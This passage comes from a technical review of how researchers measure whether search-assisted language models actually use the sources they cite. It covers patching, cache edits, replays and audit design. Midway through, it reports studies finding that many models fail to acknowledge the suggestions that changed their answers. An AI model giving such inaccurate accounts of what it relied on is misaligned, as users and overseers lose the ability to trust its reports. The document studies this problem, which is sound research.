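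Patching needs two runs that differ in a known way, such as one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant document. A researcher copies only one component's activations from the second run into the first and measures the effect on the output.

Basu and colleagues used patching to compare copied and recalled answers. Replacing the activations of about ten attention heads reduced the average probability of copied answers to below 0.05. A comparable effect on recalled answers required replacing more than 30 heads, and MLPs were also important. The two sets of components had little overlap.

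*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) found a similar separation in Qwen3-8B. Disrupting one part of the model's internal state reduced its preference for answers from the context by up to 75% but hardly affected its ability to recall facts. Together, these experiments are good evidence that copying and recalling rely on partly different mechanisms.

This is harder to use to explain a single answer. If both routes supply 1932 in the same run, disabling either one may leave the answer unchanged, just as removing one of two matching sources does.

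### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* applies patching to the citation instead of the answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question and one document, either relevant or a distractor, and told the model to cite the document only if the answer came from it. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The distractor was an unrelated fact in a sentence with the same structure.

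After writing "Kampala", the model can either start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a period. The study measures this preference as D, the difference between the scores that the model gives these two tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The effect of copying an activation from the relevant run into the distractor run is

effect = (D patched − D distractor) / (D relevant − D distractor)

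If D is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after patching, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the patch has restored half of the model's preference for citing.

Many heads and MLPs contributed to the citations, mostly in the middle layers, and no single component controlled them. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring single heads typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Near the end of the process, head 13 in layer 24 helped raise the score of the opening bracket over that of the period.

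Both runs used the same question, but copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The researchers infer that the model marks "Uganda" as something the document also mentions, and that this match is a major trigger for the citation.

If they are right, source B might get a citation for the year Harnwick Bridge opened because it names the bridge, even though it doesn't give the year. But the experiment didn't test such a document. The distractors changed both the subject and the fact, so the activation at "Uganda" might instead record that the document answers the question. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would help separate the two explanations.

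The study checked its components by making their outputs stronger or weaker:

- **Missing citations.** Strengthening the components by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out.
- **Unwarranted citations.** Weakening the components by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations of irrelevant documents.
- **Several documents.** On 6,808 questions that each required more than one document, strengthening the same components by 20% raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

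These tests show that the components affect whether this model cites, but not that a citation reflects where the answer came from. Strengthening the components increases the model's citations whether or not it used the document. The results for several documents also suggest that the study found only part of what correct citation requires.

### Where does a model's report of its source come from?

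Suppose someone asks the model, after it has answered, whether the year 1932 came from a document or from its own knowledge. The model could reread the documents, judge whether it would have known the year anyway, or draw on some trace of how it produced the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

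They used the model's key-value cache, which stores numbers computed for each token so that later tokens can use them through attention. Each token's numbers depend on all the text up to and including that token, so "What is the capital of France?" has different stored values after a document about France than after one about snow.

The experiment used up to 155 simple facts and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. The researchers then edited the cache before asking the model for its source. The model could reply "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge".

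| Edit made after the answer | Original report | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a document that says the capital of France is Tokyo | Context | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | Context | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that says Paris | Knowledge | 0% |
| Insert the stored question and answer from a run with an irrelevant document | Context | 100% |
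| Insert the stored question and answer from a run with a document that says Paris | Knowledge | 100% |

In the last two rows, the two runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", and the document in the edited run stayed in place. The report therefore depended on the state the model had stored while reading the question and answering it. Replacing the document had no effect, even though the models could quote the new document correctly. Results were nearly the same with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the inserted state.

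For the two smaller models, the researchers also calculated the average difference between the stored values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

Applying a similar change while the model was still answering also affected which source supplied the answer. It moved 51% to 71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73% to 85% from memory to the document, against the model's instructions each time. This is the best evidence in the study that the stored trace is related to which source the model actually uses.

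Still, Afendulev and colleagues caution that the trace may record whether evidence was available, whether the model used it, or both. The models could name the capital of France without help, so they may have recalled "Paris" even when the document gave it. A report of "context" might mean only that a matching document was there. The researchers calculated their average difference from pairs of this kind.

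The experiment also can't show how often such reports are right, because it included only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected.

The results suggest a problem for any product that drops retrieved pages from a conversation before the user's next question. The model would then reprocess the old question and its own answer without the pages, which is much like inserting the stored state from a run with an irrelevant document. It might report that it had answered from its own knowledge, even if the answer came from a page.

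### How accurate are the reports?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared models' reports of whether they had used a piece of information with how their answers changed when it was removed. The information, such as a user's suggestion, pointed to one answer. It counted as influential if the model gave that answer with the information present, but in at most one of four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model didn't give that answer with the information present, or also gave it in at least three of the four runs without the information. The study left out the cases in between.

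They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential cases the model reports + share of other cases it leaves unreported) / 2

A model that always or never acknowledges the information scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it scored about 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.66, acknowledging 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answers and 23% of those that had not.

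Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to end their answers by correctly stating what they had relied on, as determined by the removal tests. Balanced accuracy on suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. In the test most relevant to search, which used longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, one model improved from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. Training a model to acknowledge suggestions only in its reasoning didn't help its final answers, which still scored 0.50.

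The gains also depended on what the training covered. A model trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on tool outputs, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. A developer who trains a model to credit web pages therefore can't assume that it will also credit a file the user uploaded.

The two studies define a correct report differently. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France and the model would have said so anyway, Afendulev and colleagues treat "context" as the correct report. Under Zhou and colleagues' test, the document did not influence the answer, so the correct report is that the model relied on nothing. Neither definition is wrong, but a developer has to choose one before training a model to report its sources or judging the accuracy of its reports.

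### Would these results hold for long answers from large closed models?

Some of the general findings would probably hold for models of other sizes. A model of any size could attend to a word without using it, and a probe for any model could mistake evidence that was only available for evidence the model used. Some direct evidence supports this. Basu and colleagues also found an attention head in Llama-3-70B that points to answers, and the main result of Afendulev and colleagues held for both of their 32-billion-parameter models.

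The details are less likely to carry over to other models. When Afendulev and colleagues inserted the stored question without the answer, reports changed from "context" to "knowledge" in 97.9% and 100% of cases for the two smaller models, and in 100% and 14.2% for the two larger ones. If the location of the trace differs this much among four open models, it may be different in a closed model too. Each model needs its own probe, which may need retraining after an update. Large commercial models may also have been trained specifically to cite sources, which could give them a different mechanism from the one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

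Long answers limit these methods more than large models do. The conversations in the cache experiment had fewer than 300 tokens, whereas a research report may combine dozens of pages in hundreds of claims. The probe and the source question only distinguish the context from memory, so they can't show which source in the context a claim came from. Brink and colleagues also say that their probe works poorly when an answer has no clear name to examine. MIRAGE identifies particular documents and works on answers with several sentences, but Qi and colleagues tested it on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

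Outside researchers can't try most of these methods on closed models, but they can ask a model which sources it used, then remove a source and see whether the answer changes. The scores of 0.50 to 0.66 come from this kind of check, but the experiment used short answers and suggestions from users. A model might report its use of web pages more accurately, since developers often train models to cite them, but the experiment didn't test that.

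## What counts as influence when an agent searches many times?

A search agent runs several searches in sequence, and what it has read so far shapes each new one. A source can therefore influence the answer indirectly, by changing what the agent searches for next.

Suppose someone asks when the engineer of Harnwick Bridge died. The agent searches for the bridge and finds the town's history page, which names the engineer as Edith Marlow but doesn't mention her death. It then searches for her name, finds a biography that says she designed the bridge and died in 1967, and answers 1967.

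Leave-one-out, which removes a source from the finished context, would suggest that the history page hardly mattered, because the biography contains everything the model needs. The result may be very different if an investigator deletes the page as soon as the first search returns it and lets the agent continue from there. Here are some invented probabilities of the answer 1967:

| Source removed | Removed from the finished context | Removed during the run, with the rest replayed |
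|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The history page | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| The biography | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The history page has an influence of 0.02 in the finished context and 0.67 in the replay, because without it the agent rarely learns whose death to look up. The biography's influence is 0.82 in the finished context but only 0.12 in the replay, because without it the agent usually searches again and finds the year elsewhere. Removing a source from the finished context can therefore give too low or too high an estimate of its influence on the whole run.

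### Three ways to intervene on a run

| Intervention | What the agent can still do | What a change in the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | Answer from memory | The effect of having search at all |
| Block or falsify all the useful results | Search, but find no support for the right answer | The loss of the evidence, plus the agent's reaction to bad results |
| Remove one document at one step and replay the rest | Search as usual from that point | The document's effect on the run, including its effect on later queries |

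*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports experiments that switched search off and others that blocked the useful results. It used BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was correct. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions, and tools added 28.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools, and tools added 49.4 points. The two models scored about three points apart with tools, although search contributed much more to DeepSeek's score.

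These differences are averages, so a gain of 28.5 points could include questions that the model answered correctly from memory but got wrong after searching.

The researchers ran the blocking experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked which documents help answer each question. The researchers deleted those documents and left irrelevant ones, including some that look relevant but don't support the answer. Across six models, the average score was 26.1% with search off and 6.2% when the models could search only the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

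So the agents did worse with useless search results than with none. The researchers think that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory, and abandon good guesses when they find no support. That is plausible, but an agent might also have run out of steps or followed a misleading document to a wrong answer. Or it might have declined to answer because it found no evidence, which is sensible but counts as a failure under this score. Counting these outcomes separately would show how much of the drop each one explains.

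*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such reactions can matter with a different kind of tool. It tested models that zoom in on parts of an image before answering a question about it, and replaced every requested close-up with one from elsewhere in the image. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the model Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but 84.8% of its runs hit the limit on tool calls. The model often detected that the close-up was wrong and kept requesting another. Making it answer at the limit recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Another model, DeepEyes, scored 83.3% with the real close-ups and 83.8% with the wrong ones, so it apparently gained nothing from the real ones.

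Wang and colleagues also replaced one close-up at a time, leaving everything before it unchanged, and measured the model's preference for the correct option over the strongest wrong one on a scale from −1 to 1. For Mini-o3, the real close-up raised this preference by an average of only 0.063 more than the replacement did. Corrupting all the results can therefore have a large effect even if a typical single result has little effect. But they measured the preference immediately after each close-up, so the 0.063 doesn't include any effect on the model's later calls.

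### Do agents search to confirm their own guesses?

*LiveBrowseComp* also uses agents' search traces to identify where the key information in each query first appeared. A search for "Edith Marlow" would count as coming from a source if a history page mentioned her first, and as coming from the model if the model had already named her in its reasoning. For every model examined, more than half the queries came from the model, and in later rounds the share passed 60%.

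They then looked at searches that had returned evidence for the right answer. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This happened only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

These numbers come from the text of the runs, so they can't establish whether a page influenced the answer. An agent could drop a wrong candidate because of a page it read and never mention the page. It could also discuss a page at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

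The origin of a query is also hard to identify from the text alone. If a page says that the bridge's engineer trained in Leeds, the model may recall a name that no page has mentioned and search for it. That query would count as the model's own, although the page prompted it. A better test would be to delete the page and check whether the next query changes.

The researchers' other approach was to write questions that models can't answer from memory. Their benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, has 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. With search off, all the models they tested scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research.

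A model could hardly guess the answers to these questions, so almost every correct answer must depend on search. However, the benchmark doesn't show which documents mattered, and it will become less useful for showing that answers depend on search as newer models learn the facts in training.

### Removing one document and replaying the run

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to measure the effect of every document an agent read. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions. It could search Wikipedia up to four times and saw at most ten paragraphs per search. They then did the following:

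1. Delete one paragraph from the results of one search.
2. Keep everything before that point as it was in the original run.
3. Let the agent continue, with new queries if it chooses.
4. Compare the replay with the original.
5. Repeat this for every paragraph the agent read.

The replay excluded the 74 runs that ended after a single turn, since nothing followed that a document could have changed. The remaining runs gave 23,322 removals. Each removal applies to only one search, so a later query might return the same paragraph. In that case, the replay measures the effect of the model seeing the paragraph later.

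Each paragraph's score combines three differences:

answer = F1 of the original answer − F1 of the replayed answer

next query = nDCG of the original next search − nDCG of the replayed next search

effort = turns in the replay − turns in the original

F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer, and nDCG measures how well a search ranks the relevant documents. The differences for the answer, the next query and effort are all positive if the paragraph helped. The researchers rescaled each difference to a number from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values they observed, and added the results. The ranges were −1 to 1 for both the answer and the next query, and −2 to 3 for effort, so a paragraph with no effect scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4.

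Suppose deleting the history page lowers the answer's F1 from 1 to 0, lowers the nDCG of the next search from 0.6 to 0.2, and adds one turn. The page's score is then 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.3, above 1.4.

However, the sum can hide the most important part, which is the effect on the answer. If deleting a paragraph lowers the answer's F1 by 0.3, leaves the quality of the next search unchanged and saves a turn, the score is 0.65 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.35, so the paragraph counts as unhelpful even though the answer got worse without it.

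### Useful to the run but useless to a lone reader

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared these scores with reader utility, the improvement a paragraph brings when a model sees only that paragraph and the question.

| | Helped the run (above 1.4) | Did not help the run (1.4 or below) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to a lone reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Not useful to a lone reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

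The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so they were practically unrelated. The researchers call the 35.7% "bridge evidence" because these paragraphs seem to lead the agent to something else.

Their example is a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a reader given only that passage can't answer the question. But the agent got her name from it and searched for that name, and the new results included her party.

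This example illustrates the idea well, but its details are doubtful. Later in the paper, the researchers use the same question to illustrate redundant evidence, and mention that the agent had read at the first step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. If so, the agent already had her name and party from another passage, and deleting the first passage might have changed nothing. The researchers don't report a score for either passage.

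The 35.7% also adds little information beyond the correlation, as the researchers point out. Only 3.3% of the paragraphs were useful to a lone reader, so nearly every paragraph that helped the run had to fall into the bridge category. If the two measures were independent, the expected share would be 35.6%. The measures also look nearly independent in the table's counts, where 34.0% of the paragraphs that were useful to a lone reader helped the run, compared with 36.9% of the others.

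The lone reader was also very weak. Its average F1 was 0.017 with a paragraph and 0.012 without one, so reader utility was unlikely to predict anything. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with two search-ranking scores in place of the reader. They kept only the 9,600 cases where both scores were high or both were low, which left out 59% of the data. The paragraph helped the run in 36.7% of the high-scoring cases and 37.3% of the low-scoring ones.

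### How much of the effect is noise?

The researchers made the agent always choose its most likely token and ran everything on the same kind of hardware. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the runs exactly repeatable, but they didn't repeat any of the original runs unchanged to measure how much they vary. With so many observations, they don't expect the remaining noise to affect the overall conclusions.

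That would be reasonable for an average, where random errors tend to cancel out. It is less reasonable for a count of scores above a threshold, especially when the threshold, here 1.4, is the score for no effect. Noise moves some of the paragraphs with no effect above 1.4, so they count as helpful. Noise also pulls correlations toward zero, so a very noisy score would be unrelated to reader utility and search ranking even if the true effects were related to both.

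The paper doesn't report how often deleting a paragraph improved the run, because the 63% of paragraphs that scored 1.4 or below include both those with no effect and those whose removal helped. The averages suggest that improvements were common. Compared with the original runs, the replays averaged 0.02 higher in answer F1 and 0.05 higher in nDCG for the next search, though they took 0.13 more turns. The average score was 1.391, just below the score that indicates no effect.

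This is roughly what would happen if deleting almost any paragraph could change the course of a small model's run, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. It would also explain why there were about ten helpful paragraphs per question, although each answer depends on only two documents. Some paragraphs from other documents may have helped indirectly, as the Lingle passage is supposed to have done, but probably not that many. Rerunning the originals several times and deleting paragraphs known to be irrelevant would show how many "helpful" paragraphs to expect by chance.

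A separate analysis looked at how bridge evidence might work. Names typical of the relevant paragraphs in a search appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant paragraphs. This fits the idea that agents pick up useful names and search for them. But the method as described doesn't exclude names already in the question, which would tend to appear in both the relevant paragraphs and the next query. Names from paragraphs classified as bridge evidence also appeared in the next query less often (3.2%) than names from those classified as useless (4.5%), although this comparison used a stricter threshold of 1.6. The researchers consider the link between these names and bridge evidence inconclusive.

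They also withdrew an apparent finding that harder questions depend more on bridge evidence. The share of bridge evidence rose from 22% in replays with two turns to 42% in those with four, but extra turns in the replay raise a paragraph's score by definition, and this was enough to explain the trend.

The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt and one search system, so 35.7% is a poor estimate of how common bridge evidence is. It is still plausible that bridge evidence exists, since any question that requires two searches can produce it.

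### Why finding the evidence is not proof of using it

Replays take a lot of compute, so most studies compare ordinary runs instead. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, all using the same search tool. On 366 of the 830 questions, some agents retrieved a document that was enough to answer the question and others did not. On these questions, the agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

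Comparing agents on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, and the gap between agents that found the document and those that didn't is very large. This is still an association, because nobody chose which agents would receive the document. The agents that found it may also have reasoned better or known more about the subject.

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem, because an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and find the document that confirms it. That agent then counts as having retrieved the evidence, although it might have answered correctly with search off. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate prior knowledge from skill at writing queries, but they take the 2.2% as a sign that agents almost never answer from memory alone.

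The experiments in *LiveBrowseComp* suggest otherwise. With search off, three of the same models, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered 22.5% to 25.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With search on but the supporting documents blocked, they scored 2.3% to 9.4%. So the 2.2% measures how often agents answer correctly after searching and failing to find the evidence, not how often they know the answer before they search.

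Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that 77.5% to 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, returned no new relevant documents. Such searches may still have influence. For example, a search for the wrong engineer may lead the agent to try another name.

### Controlling one stage at a time

Instead of waiting to see which agents find the evidence, an investigator can give it to them. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, did this at several stages of a run. They used BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and ran agents built on the open models Nemotron and Qwen3.5 in four ways:

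- The agent searched unaided.
- The first search listed a page containing the answer at the top, but the agent had to choose to open it.
- The agent received a decisive passage at the start, and could then search as it liked.
- The agent received a neutral passage at the start instead.

Each version was run with and without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The first two rows of the table cover only the runs without that answer, and the accuracy gains cover both sets of runs. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

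| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source when searching unaided | 19% | 24% |
| Opened a decisive source when the first search listed the answer page at the top | 38% | 40% |
| Accuracy gain from listing the page first, compared with unaided search | 10.0 points (−4.1 to 25.0) | 22.0 points (6.0 to 38.0) |
| Accuracy gain from the decisive passage, compared with the neutral one | 22.4 points (7.7 to 40.0) | 51.0 points (35.4 to 66.0) |

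Most runs never opened a decisive source, even when the right page was at the top of the search results. A log would record that the search returned the page, but in many runs the model saw only its title and a short preview. Putting the passage at the start of the conversation had a larger effect, and the neutral passage is a good control because it also adds text there.

Nemotron often failed at the last stage. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in its context, it kept searching until it reached the limit and then gave no answer. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were correct. A large part of the problem was that Nemotron didn't stop searching, so someone who looked only at accuracy might underestimate the passage's influence.

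A larger experiment without search tools shows that the conversation can also weaken the sources' influence on the answer. With the same passages in the context, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when the conversation included the model's own confident wrong answer, and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on that answer.

The search experiment is small, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5, 26 for Nemotron and one run for each combination, so the estimates are rough. Pagadala and colleagues also note that delivering a passage can't establish which evidence the model relied on. The passage influenced the result whether Qwen3.5 took the answer straight from it or used it to find another page.

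### Sound citations from a one-sided search

A source can also influence an answer by keeping other sources out of it. Suppose someone asks whether Harnwick Bridge reduced traffic in the town, and of the ten available reports, five support a yes and five support a no. The agent reads a favorable report first, searches for more about how the bridge cut traffic, and stops after opening three favorable reports and one unfavorable one. Its answer may lean toward yes even if every citation supports its claim. Removing any one source from the finished context can't reveal the problem, because that doesn't add the reports the agent never opened.

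*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by scoring each document from −1 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side. If the favorable reports score 1 and the others −1, the average is 0 for all ten reports and 0.5 for the four the agent opened.

To test whether early reading causes such differences, they gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing documents first. Across 36 questions, the average score of the first two documents it read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75.0% had opened a different sequence of documents. The order had a weaker effect on what agents read for a set of medical questions.

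They also propose a way to estimate the average for all the documents from the few that an agent opened. It starts with a predicted score for every document and then corrects the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

The sum covers the documents the agent opened. N is the number of available documents, K is the maximum number of rounds, p is the probability that the agent would choose the document, and s is the probability that the search would last until the round in which the agent opened it. Documents the agent is more likely to choose get less weight. With ten documents and a search that always continues, a document with a 10% chance of selection gets a weight of 1, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.5.

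The full method also pulls the estimate back toward the average prediction, because the correction is unstable when an agent has read only a few documents. For the public agent, the average error was 0.57 when the estimate was the average of the opened documents, 0.24 when it used only the predictions and no information from the search, and 0.23 with the full method. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from the predictions and very little from correcting the agent's choices. The method also requires a known set of documents and the probability of each choice, which an investigator won't have for an agent on the open web.

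Xiao and colleagues prove that such a correction can't measure how much the search mattered. If a method correctly estimates the average of the same ten reports from any search, its estimates for two searches will agree on average, even if one agent read mostly favorable reports and the other mostly unfavorable ones. Measuring the effect of the search requires an intervention.

One experiment ran 4,800 searches on medical questions. Either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and the search either stopped when the agent decided or always lasted ten rounds. The experiment ran every combination three times and calculated how consistent each effect was for a given question, with 1 meaning perfect agreement between repeats. Consistency was about 0.68 for the effect of letting the agent choose documents, but only about 0.10 for the effect of letting it decide when to stop. A single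 pair of runs is therefore moderately informative about how an agent's choices change what it reads on a particular question, but provides almost no information about the effect of its stopping.

These scores describe only the documents that the agents opened. An agent that read three favorable reports and one unfavorable one could still write a balanced answer, and the experiment didn't test whether the agents' answers were balanced.

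## How can the four be measured together, and on a product one does not control?

Someone who controls a search-assisted system can measure all four properties on the same answers, which is better than combining results from separate studies. Suppose one study finds that 80% of a system's citations point to a source that supports the claim, and another finds that 55% point to a source that influenced the answer. The share that do both could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Narrowing that range requires measuring both properties for each citation.

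### One audit from start to finish

1. Draw questions at random from those that users ask, and group the ones about the same fact.
2. Run the system on each question, and save the search trace, the context, the answer and a copy of every page.
3. Grade how relevant each source is to the question, without showing the grader the answer.
4. Split the answer into claims, and judge whether the cited sources support each one.
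5. For a random subsample of answers, remove each source in turn and generate the answer again.
6. Repeat the unchanged runs for the same subsample, mixed in with the changed ones.
7. Resample the groups of questions to get confidence intervals.

The table shows what this requires for an answer with ten sources and eight claims.

| Step | Access needed | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system and save everything | The full log, including the context | 1 run |
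| Grade relevance | The text of the sources | 10 judgments |
| Judge support | The answer and the text of the sources | 1 call to split the answer, 8 judgments |
| Remove each source | The ability to edit the context and run the model again | 10 runs |
| Repeat the unchanged run | The same | 1 run for each repeat |
| Resample | The results | None |

Testing ten sources by removal therefore takes about eleven runs per answer, or 55 if the auditor runs each version five times to allow for noise. For 200 questions, the relevance and support steps take 3,800 short calls, and removal would take 11,000 full answers. Restricting removal to 50 of the questions reduces this to 2,750. If the auditor wants to include effects on a search agent's later queries, each removal also requires new searches.

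*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied which source an agent cites when several support the same fact. Selvam and Ghosh saved the agent's transcripts, changed one thing in each, and generated the final answer again. Two of their precautions are worth copying. First, they chose the sources to test without seeing which ones the agent had cited. An auditor who picks citations because they look doubtful will overestimate how often citations fail. Second, they had a program compare each edited transcript with the original and stop if anything other than the intended edit had changed.

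When they generated answers again from identical transcripts, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a source changed. They estimate that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variance in the effects they measured with one generation per version. Two generations per version would halve that part and leave about 78% of the total variance, whereas using the same number of runs to double the questions would leave 50%. When runs are limited, adding questions is therefore better for estimating an average, but judging a particular citation requires repeated generations.

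Resampling matters because claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 50 answers contain eight claims each, and results for claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 claims then provide about as much information as 129 independent ones (400 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 129).

A bootstrap accounts for this. The auditor draws 50 questions at random from the 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor keeps all the claims for each drawn question and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Selvam and Ghosh did this 20,000 times, drawing groups of questions instead of single ones because their 113 cases covered only 89 independent facts.

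### What to do with each combination of support and influence

Suppose the audit yields 400 pairs of a claim and a source cited for it. These numbers are invented:

| | Removing the source clearly lowers the claim's probability | Removing the source has no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 190 | 130 |
| The source does not support the claim | 30 | 50 |

The 190 citations in the first cell are sound, and the only thing left to check is whether the source itself is right.

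The 130 citations whose sources support the claims but had no clear effect on the answer should stay, because readers can use them to check the claims. Removing several sources at once can show where else the model could have got a claim.

The 30 citations whose sources influenced the answer but don't support the claim are the most urgent. The model probably misread the source. Someone has to compare the source with the claim and correct the answer, since deleting the citation would leave the error in place.

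For the last 50, the citation is useless. If another source in the context supports the claim, the answer should cite that source instead. Otherwise, the claim needs new evidence or should be removed.

The table leaves out sources that the answer doesn't cite, such as the card club's page. These can influence the answer too, so the auditor should test them the same way.

### ProvenAI

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a system that measures an answer's correctness, the match between its citations and the expected documents, and each document's influence on the answer. A 3-billion-parameter model receives ten retrieved documents for a HotpotQA question and cites up to two of them. The system compares the titles of the cited documents with those of the documents that HotpotQA's annotators marked as necessary. This comparison is closer to a relevance grade than to a support judgment,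 because the system does not check whether a cited document supports the answer.

To measure influence, the system removes one document at a time and generates the answer again. Each document then gets one of four labels:

| | Influence score at or above the threshold | Influence score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

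"Hallucinated citation" is a misleading name. A perfectly good citation could get this label if another document gives the same fact.

The software that runs the model doesn't report probabilities, so the influence score compares only texts:

score = 0.8 × change in words + 0.2 × change in citations

The change in words is the number of distinct words that appear in only one of the two answers, divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. The change in citations is the same calculation for the cited documents.

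Suppose the original answer is "Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932", citing source A. Without source C, the model writes "Harnwick Bridge opened in 1930" and still cites A. The two answers share four of their six distinct words, so the score is 0.8 × (1 − 4/6) ≈ 0.27. If the model instead writes "The bridge in Harnwick opened to traffic in 1932", the answers share five of eight distinct words and the score is 0.30, so the harmless rewording scores higher than the wrong year.

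### What a changed answer proves

Faizan and Alharthi prove that a change in the answer's wording reflects a change in the model's probabilities if two conditions hold. The model must always choose its most likely token. With the document present, it must also give that token a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half, at every step until the answers diverge.

Consider the first token at which the answers differ. With the document, the original token has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Without it, the model prefers some other token, so the original one can have a probability of at most one half. Its probability has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a minimum for the KL divergence, the measure of distance that MIRAGE also uses:

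KL ≥ 2 × (½ − ε)²

If the model gives its chosen tokens at least 95%, ε is 0.05 and the divergence is at least 0.405.

The reverse is not true. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.6 without it. The model writes the same token both times and the score is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.226. (The paper gives 0.092 for this example, which seems to be a mistake.) So a "low influence" label doesn't mean that a document had no effect.

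A positive score shows only that the document affected the probability of some word, and that word may have nothing to do with the claim an auditor cares about.

### How much evidence ProvenAI provides

In the main evaluation, the model answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions correctly, and the average score for matching citations was 71.6%. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal step because it would have required about eleven times as many runs. The results list an average influence of zero only because the system didn't measure it. Running the removal step on 200 random questions would have taken about 2,200 runs and given a usable estimate of how often cited documents have no effect, with a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points.

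The finding about influence comes from one example. The question was whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said that both were American and cited the two right documents. The removal step labeled one of these "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It labeled seven of the eight uncited documents "uncited influential". Faizan and Alharthi suggest that pages about other American filmmakers made the answer more stable.

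The scores could have another explanation. The ten documents' average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or more. Removing the document with the supposedly hallucinated citation therefore changed much of the output. When removing almost any document changes nearly all the words, the score may be measuring rewording or a change of format.

The threshold also largely determines how many documents count as influential, because it is the median of the document scores for that question, unless the median falls below a fixed minimum. With ten different scores above the minimum, five documents will count, whether the effects are all large or all tiny. Eight could count here only because several documents had the same score. An auditor should instead set the threshold from repeated runs with nothing changed.

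### Products whose context the auditor cannot edit

Removal requires access to the context, which outsiders don't have for commercial search products. They have three other options:

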